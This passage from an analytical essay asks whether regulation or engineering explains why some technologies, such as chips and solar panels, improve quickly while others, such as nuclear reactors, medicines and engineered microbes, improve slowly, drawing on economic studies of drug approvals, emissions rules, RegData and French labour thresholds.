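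Another October rule changes the hearings in which opponents contest a licence. These often took years, partly because they waited for NRC staff to finish their technical review. Now they will start as soon as the agency accepts an objection. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most hearings to take about a year. The rule leaves safety standards unchanged. In November, the agency announced that its independent committee of reactor experts would concentrate on new designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

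The changes most likely to affect construction costs are taking longer. In July 2026, the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep the existing dose limits. Facilities would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limits. McDermott reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks companies designing smaller ones could move faster. If Nieh is right, ALARA was not adding much to costs at existing plants, though it might still have affected how companies designed new ones.

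In March, NRC officials said they would meet the November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the planned date for the final rules on radiation, environmental reviews and reactor licensing had slipped to February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

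Licensing has already become faster. The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. The first went to the developer TerraPower for a plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The second, in September, went to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, for a small reactor at Clinch River. That review took 14 months (NRC 2026), the same as the average before Calvert Cliffs. The third, in November, allows four small gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) calls it the first American permit for a reactor of this type in nearly 60 years.

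These permits aren't yet evidence about construction costs, because a company receives its permit before it spends most of the money. Faster permits also do little to raise productivity on site. At Vogtle in Georgia and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than the rates in industry guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

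## What do medicines, engineered microbes and car exhaust show?

Drug companies, like reactor builders, cannot sell a product without a federal licence, and their costs have also risen for decades. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar of drug research produced about a hundredth as many new medicines in 2010 as in 1950. Kurzweil counts drugs among the technologies whose price-performance doubles every year, so this decline is a serious exception to his claim if regulation caused it.

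### A Moore's law in reverse

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year by the industry's research spending. The number of drugs approved per dollar fell exponentially between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. They called this pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

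The number of new drugs did not fall. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay by Scannell, reports that approvals varied between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010 and have roughly doubled since. Research spending grew much faster. *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a report by the US Congressional Budget Office, puts it at $83 billion in 2019, about ten times the yearly figure for the 1980s after adjusting for inflation. Drugs per dollar is a crude measure, because it counts a vaccine that ends a pandemic the same as a slightly better cancer drug. But the industry's finances also got worse. In the early 1960s, its profits were about twice its research spending, and now they are less than its research spending.

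The 2012 study proposed four main causes:

- Old drugs keep working and become cheap when their patents expire, so a new drug has to beat a growing stock of good, cheap ones.
- Regulators tighten their requirements after each safety scandal and seldom loosen them again.
- Companies got used to spending more, because a successful drug earned so much.
- Researchers put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which is fast but a poor guide to what helps patients.

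In the later essay, Scannell gives most weight to the stock of old drugs. Generics, cheap copies of drugs whose patents have expired, rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. They push research toward diseases that scientists cannot imitate well in the laboratory. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure respond to drugs much as people do, so researchers found good treatments for both, and those treatments are now cheap. Advanced Alzheimer's disease has no such animal model, and most candidate drugs fail in patients.

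*Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, finds that loosening regulation of generic manufacturers discouraged the development of new drugs, although consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost. The price of AIDS drugs, which Kurzweil uses as evidence of exponential progress, fell in poor countries largely because manufacturers there sold cheap generic copies, so the lower price doesn't show how efficiently companies can discover drugs.

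### What the 1962 law did

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. The FDA kept it off the American market under a law that required evidence of safety, but the manufacturer could still hand it out for experiments with almost no supervision. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets, and that ten women who took them had babies with deformities. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over trials in humans and abolished the deadline after which an application took effect automatically.

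New drugs became much rarer. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year on the American market in 1951–62 and 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he assumed that companies introduce drugs to close the gap between the number of formulas they want to sell, *N*\*, and the number they already have, *N*:

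new drugs in a year = *k* × (*N*\* − *N*)

Peltzman let the target number of new drugs, *N*\*, depend on how many prescriptions Americans filled and how much they spent on doctors. When he fitted the model to 1948–62, he found that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap between the actual number and the target each year. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than appeared. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the 1962 law. By his estimate, consumers saved about $100 million a year on useless drugs and lost $350 million to $450 million from fewer new drugs, less information and weaker competition.

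The forecast is uncertain. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to changes in demand, but he had only 15 years of data to fit it to. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object that he blamed the law for everything the model could not explain. The thalidomide disaster had also made doctors and companies more cautious, toxicologists had developed more expensive tests, and chemists may have used up the easiest discoveries of the 1950s. Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, thought that companies would have tested fewer risky drugs even if the FDA had done nothing for a few years.

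The FDA argued in 1974 that the law had removed only trivial drugs, because the number of important new drugs had not changed. The evidence for this is poor. Most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline, and recently introduced compounds' share of drug sales fell from 20% in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71. Experts whose ratings Peltzman examined judged fewer than a tenth of new drugs ineffective, both before and after the law.

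### The comparison with Britain

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate the law's effect from other causes. British companies had the same science available and faced the same fear after thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The table shows the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set to 100.

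| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

During the 1960s, productivity fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. When Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, its productivity began to fall faster than America's. The first row covers only two years, but the timing in both countries suggests that regulation was one cause among several.

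To measure its share, the team fitted the equation

log(*N*/*E*) = *a* + *b* × *D* + *c* × *T*

where *N* is the number of new drugs, *E* is research spending about five years earlier, *D* is 0 before the law and 1 after it, and *T* counts the years. They set *c* equal to the British decline of 15% a year, which stands for everything except American regulation. The estimate of *b* was −0.85, so the law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by *e* to the power 0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the equation gave factors as low as 1.8. These estimates are probably too low, because British companies also wanted to sell in the United States, and the cost of meeting American rules lowered their productivity too.

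American drug research productivity was already falling by about 10% a year in 1954–60. When the later trend is estimated from the data instead of borrowed from Britain, the decline after 1960 is 9% a year, apart from the sudden drop in 1962. The law therefore seems to have made drug research permanently more expensive in one step, without speeding up the decline in productivity. This conclusion is tentative because the earlier rate comes from only seven years of data.

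The 1962 law's estimated effect, a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, is also small beside the hundredfold fall in productivity. If those estimates are right and nothing else had changed, productivity would still have fallen between 43-fold and 56-fold by 2010 without the law. Regulators may have added similar costs after later scandals, as the 2012 study suggests, but nobody has measured their combined effect.

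The evidence that regulation delayed finished drugs is stronger. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. William Wardell, a pharmacologist whose work Seidman describes, compared the drugs on sale in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States lagged considerably behind. Grabowski and colleagues assumed, from the best figures they could find, that the average time between research spending and a drug's launch had grown from two and a half years to eight since the early 1950s. That increase of five and a half years is within the five to ten years that Kurzweil attributes to the FDA, though better safety testing would have caused some of the increase under any law.

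*The Impact of Regulation on Industrial Innovation* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1979) quotes Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, on whether regulation reduces innovation: "Indeed it does. It must." He thought the real question was whether regulation achieved something more important while harming research as little as possible.

### Drug research since the 1990s

Since 1992, Congress has let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency now aims to decide most standard applications within about a year. Research productivity still kept falling until about 2010, so slow decisions cannot be the main cause of the decline. Regulation is more likely to raise costs through the trials that companies must run before they apply, but companies would need many of these trials anyway to find out whether their drugs work.

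Since 2010, the decline has stopped and productivity has risen a little. Scannell attributes this to genetics, which helps researchers find the cause of some rare diseases and test drugs on the right patients. The new drugs therefore tend to treat fewer people each. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, found that efficiency had stabilized but had not recovered in a sustained way, mainly because so many drugs still fail late in testing. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025.

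### Reading DNA became far cheaper

The cost of reading DNA fell even faster than the cost of computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, which means it halved every 14 months on average. It fell fastest between 2007 and 2012, from several million dollars to less than $10,000, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once.

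A company could sell a faster sequencing machine to a research laboratory without FDA approval. The agency first authorized one of the new high-speed machines for medical use in 2013, after most of the fall in sequencing costs. In the same month, it ordered 23andMe to stop selling health reports based on customers' DNA, and it did not allow any of them back until 2015. The FDA delayed the reports, but sequencing kept getting cheaper, so in this case Kurzweil's complaint about the FDA is compatible with his claim about trends.

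Regulation does not explain the whole difference between sequencing and drugs. An engineer can check within days whether a machine has read a known piece of DNA correctly, but a drug company may need years to learn whether a drug helps patients live longer. Scannell also points out that drugs per dollar fell between 1950 and 2010 even though many research tools, such as automated screening of molecules and computer modelling, became much cheaper. If the hardest step is predicting what will work in a human body, cheaper tools for the other steps help little, with or without FDA regulation.

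### Did stem-cell research flow around the limits?

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any tissue in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines, so that taxpayers' money would not encourage the destruction of more embryos. Officials said more than 60 such lines existed, but only about 20 became available to researchers. Scientists could still use private or state money, and California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. President Barack Obama lifted the federal limits in 2009.

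In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured how the limits affected American science. They used citations to track who built on the early discoveries, and compared American research with research elsewhere before and after the announcement. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered. If output was that far below normal for two to three years, American laboratories lost about a year of work.

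The recovery came from scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. Both groups had more ways to get round the limits than other scientists in the United States, for example through private donations or a collaborator's laboratory abroad. Kurzweil's picture of progress flowing around an obstacle fits the total better than the individual researchers, some of whom probably left the field.

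A second way around the limits appeared in 2006. Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi, at Kyoto University, turned skin cells from adult mice into cells much like embryonic ones by adding four genes. In 2007, Yamanaka's and Thomson's groups each did the same with human cells. Researchers could now make versatile stem cells without an embryo. This fits Kurzweil's picture well.

However, it is unclear whether the American limits led to the discovery. Yamanaka worked in Japan, where the rules on embryo research were also strict. His team found the four genes by testing 24 candidates, most of which they chose based on earlier research on embryonic stem cells. A complete worldwide ban on that research might therefore have prevented the discovery of the alternative too. The American limits delayed one kind of research in the United States by about a year, but they restricted only federal funding,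 so they are weak evidence about what happens when a government bans a product.

### Engineered microbes

Engineered microbes are a better example of a technology that regulation may have stopped. Niko McCarty argues in *All the microbes you can't have* (Works in Progress, 2026) that an American law on industrial chemicals has kept almost all engineered microbes from being used outdoors.

In 1983, the company AGS asked for permission to spray crops with a common bacterium from which it had deleted one gene. The gene helps ice form on leaves, so deleting it might protect plants from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued to stop the trial, and AGS could not start until 1987. Protesters then uprooted about 2,000 of its 2,400 strawberry plants.

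The lawsuit led the White House to decide which agency should regulate such organisms. In 1986, it published a framework that relied on existing laws rather than a new one. Under this framework, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats an engineered microbe as a new chemical if it combines DNA from different genera, the groups one level above species. The EPA must then review the microbe under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It may clear the microbe, reject it, or issue an order that limits how much the company can make and specifies how the company must destroy what is left.

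McCarty reports that researchers filed more than 240 applications between 1987 and 2018, and that the EPA approved only a few microbes for widespread use. He writes that in 1997 it approved a bacterium that supplies nitrogen to alfalfa, the only microbe cleared for limited commercial sale. Companies cannot easily learn from these cases because the EPA keeps the applications private and has never published a checklist of what it requires.

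Official sources confirm much of this account. NSCEB (2026), a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, lists the chemicals law as covering cross-genus microbes that no other agency regulates. The EPA's records include the 1997 approval. GAO's *Biotechnology* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, covers microbes that could clean up pollution. According to a summary by Legis1, the auditors found that none was commercially available and blamed unclear jurisdiction, inadequate testing standards and public distrust.

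McCarty's figure of 240 applications does not separate outdoor releases from microbes that never leave a factory, which the same law covers. The EPA has cleared many of these factory uses, including engineered yeasts for making fuel ethanol, so his figures do not give a rejection rate. The EPA's 1997 rules also provide a shorter, 60-day review for field experiments, and McCarty mentions dozens of field trials. The main obstacle is therefore getting from a trial to a product that farmers or mining companies can buy.

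### Was it the law that stopped them?

The best evidence that the chemicals law matters comes from similar microbes that it does not cover. Pivot Bio sells bacteria that supply nitrogen to crops, and farmers use them on millions of acres a year. The law does not apply because the company rearranged genes within one organism instead of adding DNA from another genus. ZBiotics sells a drink containing bacteria that do have DNA from another genus and are meant to break down a toxic substance formed from alcohol. These bacteria come under food rules because people swallow them, and they needed no approval before sale, although they end up in the environment through sewage. A different EPA office handles engineered microbes that kill pests, and these can also reach the market.

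These products show that companies can make and sell engineered microbes, but not that every blocked idea would have worked. Breaking down plastic in a landfill or extracting metal from rock may need genes found only in another genus, which would rule out Pivot's solution, but such microbes would also have to survive outdoors. In one experiment that McCarty describes, the population of laboratory *E. coli* in soil fell 100,000-fold in eight days. The National Academies reported in a presentation that few if any engineered microbial communities for outdoor use had commercial approval. They gave the approval process as one reason, but also noted that such products are hard to engineer and may not be profitable, because a customer might need to apply them only once.

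Other countries provide a test of whether the technology would have succeeded without the American law. An Israeli committee usually decides on applications within a few months, and in under a year it approved a field release of bacteria that light up near buried explosives. Yet McCarty names no country where companies sell many cross-genus microbes for outdoor use. Perhaps the American market is so important that investors gave up everywhere, as AI Impacts thinks happened with nuclear power. Or the technology may not have been good enough to sell. The American law probably prevented some products, but nobody can say how many.

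Laboratory work continued. Engineers in Texas modified a natural enzyme that digests the plastic in water bottles, cutting the time from weeks to less than a day. Researchers at Cornell found changes that would let a bacterium extract rare-earth metals 73% faster. But there is no long record of prices or performance for microbes used outdoors, so it is impossible to say whether an exponential trend would have developed. Marginal Revolution argues that this missing record is part of the damage done by regulation, because companies improve a new product by making and selling it. The first version is seldom the best or the safest, and if regulators block it, nobody develops the much better later versions.

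Some caution was reasonable, because a microbe can multiply after release. In the 1980s, Estonian researchers released bacteria that eat phenol, a toxic chemical, and traces of the inserted gene are still in the soil. But the boundary between genera is a poor guide to danger. About a third of the 93,000 microbial genomes in one study contained DNA that had moved between genera. In 2020, biologists split the genus *Lactobacillus* into several genera, so moving a gene between some of its former members now triggers a review that wasn't required before.

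### Cleaner cars by law

The government created demand for technology to clean car exhaust, which few people would have bought otherwise. A driver who pays for a cleaner car gets almost none of the benefit, because everyone in the city shares the cleaner air. Carmakers therefore had little reason to compete on emissions. In 1969, the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case with a consent decree.

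The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and about 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress knew that no car on sale could meet these limits. The law let manufacturers choose the technology. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine, but most manufacturers chose the catalytic converter, a ceramic block coated with platinum and similar metals that turns carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA also had to make sure filling stations sold unleaded petrol.

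Most new American cars had catalytic converters in the 1975 model year, but Congress and the EPA had to postpone the original emission limits. The table gives those limits in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Original limit and date | Actual limit in 1975 | Original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unburned fuel | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | from 1994 |

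The government could make carmakers look for a solution, but the delays show how much the result and its timing still depended on engineering. Removing nitrogen oxides requires a different chemical reaction from burning off leftover fuel, and one catalyst can do both only if the engine mixes air and fuel very precisely. That precision required oxygen sensors and electronic controls, which became standard only around 1981.

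Patent records support the view that the law caused the search. Jaegul Lee, Francisco Veloso and colleagues found in *Forcing technological change* (2010) that companies patented more emission-control inventions as American standards became stricter. These patents cannot show whether invention increased overall, because carmakers may have moved engineers from other projects. In Western Europe, converters were also available, but they became standard on new petrol cars only when European limits required them around 1993, about 18 years after the United States.

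The long-term improvement was also roughly exponential. Before federal limits, a typical American car emitted at least 12 grams of unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides per mile. By 2025, rules adopted in 2014 limited the average new car to 0.03 grams, about a 400-fold reduction, or a halving every seven years. This trend tracks legal requirements and leaves out what buyers paid for the equipment, so it does not measure price-performance, unlike the trends for computers or solar modules. Still, most of this improvement would probably not have happened without the limits, because manufacturers would have had few customers for it.

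## Is it regulation or engineering that separates fast technologies from slow ones?

Since the 1970s, computers and software have improved much faster than reactors, medicines and most other physical technologies. A popular explanation is that governments left software alone but regulated nearly everything else. The investor Peter Thiel is the best-known advocate of this view. In a talk transcribed in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he described a "narrow cone of progress" around bits, meaning computers, the internet and mobile software, and said the world of atoms had advanced more slowly. In other talks, he has blamed regulation for much of the difference.

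Software also differs from physical technology in ways unrelated to law. A programmer can test a change in minutes and copy the result at almost no cost, whereas an engineer who redesigns a reactor has to build another one. Thiel's division between bits and atoms is also blurry, because he counts computers among the bits even though their chips are physical objects made in extremely complicated factories.

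### Does regulation slow economic growth?

In 2020, the economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto published the most quoted estimate of the cost of American regulation. They used RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rules in force each year. A program estimates which industries each passage applies to. The economists fitted a model of growth, in which rules distort companies' investment, to data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. They concluded that the build-up of rules had reduced American economic growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980.

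By the study's estimate, the economy would have been about 25% larger in 2012 if the number of rules had stayed at its 1980 level. (That is roughly 0.8 percentage points a year for 32 years; compounding would bring the gap to nearly 30%.) According to Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*, White House economists had already cited a 2016 version of the study to argue that deregulation would stimulate growth.

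The estimate has several weaknesses. A word count gives the same weight to a "must" about record-keeping as to one that rules out a whole design. Rules may also be partly a result of an industry's growth or accidents. The 25% figure depends on the model being right about a hypothetical economy. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, leaves out most of what safety and pollution rules are meant to achieve, such as cleaner air.

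A cut in regulation offers a more direct test. In 2001, a new government in the Canadian province of British Columbia began limiting its total number of rules and eventually removed about 36% of them. Coffey and McLaughlin's *Regulation and Economic Growth* estimates that each 1% increase in the number of rules lowers yearly growth by 0.028 percentage points. By that estimate, the cut raised yearly growth by about one percentage point. But this is one province, and the same government also cut income taxes sharply in 2001. A comparison with other provinces can account for changes that affected all of Canada, but not for other changes that British Columbia made at the same time.

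### New companies and job turnover

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the same database and reached a very different conclusion. In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (2018), they studied the long decline in dynamism, the rate at which businesses open and close and workers change jobs. New establishments fell from 13.7% of all American business establishments in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, while federal regulation grew.

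Those two trends could easily be a coincidence, so the economists compared 75 industries between 1999 and 2013. They fitted the equation

*Y* = *a* + *b* × log(*R*) + industry effect + year effect

where *Y* is an industry's yearly rate of startups, job creation or job destruction, and *R* is its amount of regulation. The industry effect allows for lasting differences, such as restaurants opening and closing more often than steel mills. The year effect removes anything that affects all industries equally, such as a recession. If regulation reduces dynamism, *b* should be negative for startups and job creation.

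They found no significant effect on any of the three rates. The result was the same when they allowed for delays of up to two years and when they separated rules aimed at one industry from general ones. Dynamism had declined in both lightly and heavily regulated industries, although the most regulated tenth faced at least ten times as much regulation as the least regulated tenth. Both economists had expected a large effect. The result also went against Tabarrok's leanings, since Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, has criticized the regulation of reactors and engineered microbes.

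The estimated effect of regulation was not statistically significant, but the data were precise enough to limit how large any harm plausibly was. For startups, the estimate of *b* was 0.66 with a standard error of 1.04, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 2.7. Regulation grew by about 3.3% a year in the average industry, or nearly 60% over the whole period. At the lower, most harmful end of the interval, that growth would have reduced the startup rate by about 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 10.6%.

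However, the year effect also hides any harm that regulation does to every industry equally. Goldschlag and Tabarrok describe a theory by the economist Mancur Olson in which rules are like pebbles thrown into a stream. No single pebble matters, but enough of them dam the stream. Kurzweil uses almost the same image to argue that the water flows around the stones. If the accumulated rules slowed the whole economy at once, a comparison between industries would miss it.

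The economist Andreas Madestam, commenting on the study when it appeared, also warned that new technology can change both an industry's need for rules and its need for workers, so industries with fast-growing regulation may differ in other ways too. He suggested studying the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which suddenly increased regulation in finance but not in most other industries.

*Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, a reply from the Mercatus Center, the research group that publishes RegData, attributes the conflicting results in this field to different ways of measuring entrepreneurship. When it lets the effect of regulation vary by industry and over time, it finds that more regulation does go with declining dynamism. But a more flexible model can also fit more coincidences. Neither side has a better measure of regulation than RegData, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's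 *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?*, a response from a free-market group, calls the best such dataset yet devised.

### What happens at 50 employees

French law provides a sharper comparison because companies take on new obligations once they reach 50 employees. They have to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many companies stop growing just short of 50. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) examines whether these companies also stop inventing.

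They found that the share of companies with patents drops sharply just below the threshold. This could be because unambitious companies collect there, so the team also looked at how manufacturers react to good luck. A company usually applies for more patents when foreign demand grows for something it already exports. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than others, as we would expect if they were afraid of growing past 50.

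Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy by treating the rules as a tax on the profits of larger companies. Innovation rises with company size, but above 50 employees it rises about 5% less steeply. In their model, this corresponds to a profit tax of 2.6%, which reduces total innovation by 5.7% and yearly growth from 1.72% to 1.62%. About four-fifths of the loss comes from companies of a given size inventing less, and the rest mostly from fewer new companies.

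The drop near the threshold is much better established than these national figures. The two slopes, 1.80 and 1.71 in the team's units, differ by 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference could easily be chance. When the team allowed for this uncertainty, the middle half of their results ranged from a 1% to a 10% loss of innovation. Among exporting manufacturers, which invent more, they estimated a loss of 14% to 15%. The calculation also extends evidence from companies with 10 to 100 employees to the whole economy, though the team reports similar results when it includes much larger companies.

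The rules seem to reduce only incremental inventions. Among the tenth of patents most cited by later patents, there was hardly any drop near the threshold. This is probably because a small improvement might take a company from 49 employees to 52, where the new rules cost more than the improvement earns, while a breakthrough can earn many times what the rules cost. However, highly cited patents are rare, so the test could miss a proportional effect on them. In contrast, an earlier study that compared the same multinational companies across countries found that job-protection laws reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones.

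Exponential trends usually consist of many small steps, so incremental inventions matter a great deal to them. But the French rules in this study are labour rules, and inventors don't need a works council's permission to sell a new product. The study shows that regulation can reduce invention just by making it less attractive for firms to grow, but it doesn't measure the effect of requiring a licence for a design.

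### Why growth rates can't settle the question

None of these studies measures how fast a technology improves. Economic growth is closer to an average over everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it:

growth ≈ (*s*₁ × *g*₁) + (*s*₂ × *g*₂) + …

where *s* is a product's share of spending and *g* is its rate of improvement. Suppose people spend 2% of their money on computers, which improve by 40% a year, and 98% on other things, which improve by 1%. The economy grows by about 1.8% a year. If regulators halted all progress in computers, growth would fall to about 1%. It would fall by the same amount if computers kept improving and everything else slowed to 0.2%. A drag of 0.8 points could therefore mean the end of Moore's law or no effect on it at all.

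A small change in the rate of innovation can matter in a fast-moving technology. Suppose innovation fell by the French estimate of 5.7% in a technology whose cost halves every two years, and that the rate of improvement fell by the same percentage. The halving time would lengthen by only about six weeks, but after 30 years the cost would be about 1.8 times what it would otherwise have been, because the technology would have missed almost one full halving.

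Startup rates measure technical progress even less directly. A few large companies can improve a product quickly, as Intel and its rivals did with processors, and many new restaurants may open without advancing any technology.

### How connected parts slow progress

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation that involves no regulation. They wanted to know why learning rates are usually steady and why they differ between technologies. In their model, a technology consists of parts, and a change to one part forces changes in others. Engineers improve it by trial and error:

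1. They pick a part at random.
2. They find every part that would have to change with it.
3. They try new versions of all those parts, whose costs come out at random.
4. They keep the new versions if the total cost of those parts is lower, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The number of parts that change together, including the one the engineers picked, is *d*. This is the design complexity. After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows

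cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(*γd*))

where *γ* measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. If every cost between zero and some maximum is equally likely, *γ* is 1.

Suppose a cooling system has a pump, a pipe and a tank, and each part costs $10 after years of improvement. A new version of any part is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $100. If engineers can replace the pump alone, one new pump in ten will be cheaper. If a new pump also requires a new pipe and a new tank, the three together have to cost less than $30, and the chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about one in 222. The more parts that have to be replaced together (*d*), the faster the chance of success shrinks as the technology gets better.

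The table shows the model's results for different values of *d*, with *γ* equal to 1. The success rates are for parts that already cost a tenth of the maximum.

| Parts that change together (*d*) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Learning rate | Increase in total attempts needed to cut cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 2% | 29% | 100 times |
| 3 | 0.45% | 21% | 1,000 times |
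| 5 | 0.03% | 13% | 100,000 times |

Many real technologies have a learning rate of about 20%, which the model gives when *γd* is 3. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate, though having more parts prolongs the slow early phase. A chip with billions of transistors can therefore improve quickly if engineers can change one kind of part without redesigning the rest.

In most real designs, some parts have more connections than others. McNerney and colleagues show that the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such bottleneck, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. A technology can therefore stall for years and then recover without any change in regulation, which makes it risky to infer the effects of laws from a cost curve.

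The model is a simplification, because real engineers don't choose at random and can redesign a product so that its parts depend less on one another. The value of *d* also depends on how finely one divides the technology, since a car's electrical system could count as one part or hundreds. The model shows that engineering alone could produce large differences in speed, but nobody has used it to measure how much of the gap between chips and reactors comes from design complexity.

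### Which fields are fast and which are slow?

Patent-based estimates by Singh and colleagues confirm Thiel's basic contrast. The 20 fastest-improving fields all depend on software. Computer chips improve by an estimated 36.5% a year, and 106 of the 174 fields in computing and communications (61%) improve faster than that, compared with only about 6% of other fields.

Regulation is a much worse explanation for the slow technologies. The slowest fields mostly cover simple objects that hardly anyone regulates, such as handles, clothes hangers and hammocks. The table gives some of Singh and colleagues' estimates and shows whether each product usually needs American approval for safety or emissions before sale.

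| Field | Improvement, % a year | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Software for managing networks | 229 | No |
| Software for measuring and controlling engines | 176 | As part of the engine |
| Liquid-crystal displays | 129 | No |
| Semiconductor devices | 43 | No |
| Medical diagnostic instruments | 23 | Usually |
| Catheters, stents and similar devices | 21 | Yes |
| Combustion engines | 14 | Yes, for emissions |
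| Electric motors | 9 | No |
| Medicines | 7 | Yes |
| Hammocks and other camping equipment | 3.4 | No |
| Candles | 2.8 | No |

Some technologies improve quickly and others slowly under both heavy and light regulation. Engine-control software is among the fastest-improving technologies, although governments regulate engine emissions closely. Medical devices improve faster than electric motors, which are less regulated. These are selected examples, so they don't show the average effect of regulation, but they do show that light regulation is neither necessary for rapid progress nor enough to produce it.

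The team estimated these rates from a measure called centrality, which is high when a patent lies on many of the citation paths that connect other patents. Inventions in central fields probably benefit more from advances elsewhere. Among 30 technologies with measured performance, centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so it accounts for about 64% of the variation (0.8 squared) without any information about regulation. The number of patents in a field, a rough guide to research effort, accounts for about 2% of the variation in the estimated rates.

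That leaves about a third of the variation for regulation, measurement error and everything else. But regulation's share could be larger, because regulation might also affect centrality. If a licensing system discourages outsiders from building on a field's inventions, the field's patents will receive fewer citations and look less central.

The estimates also would not reflect the effect of a rule that held back a technology's performance without changing its patent citations. The team's formula can produce only positive rates, so it cannot represent a technology becoming more expensive, as American reactors did. It gives medicines an improvement rate of 7% a year, although the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for 60 years.

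### Small units and large ones

Builders get far more practice with solar panels than with nuclear reactors. One gigawatt of capacity takes about 2.5 million 400-watt panels but only one large reactor. A factory can try a new production method on one batch of panels and know within weeks whether it works, while a reactor builder may wait ten years for the result of one attempt.

The number of units makes a large difference even if reactors and solar panels have the same learning rate. Suppose each doubling of the number of units cuts costs by 20%. By 2015, the world had begun building capacity equal to about 500 large reactors. Going from one reactor to 500 takes nine doublings and makes reactors about seven times cheaper. The first gigawatt of solar capacity takes 2.5 million panels. Going from one panel to 2.5 million takes 21 doublings and makes panels more than 100 times cheaper.

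The long fall in solar module prices fits this pattern, which seems to hold more widely. In 2020, Charlie Wilson, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues compared energy technologies of many sizes and found that smaller units tended to have higher learning rates.

A shortage of practice can explain why reactors improved slowly, but not why they became more expensive. Something must have made each new American reactor harder to build than the last, whether stricter rules, larger designs or worse management.

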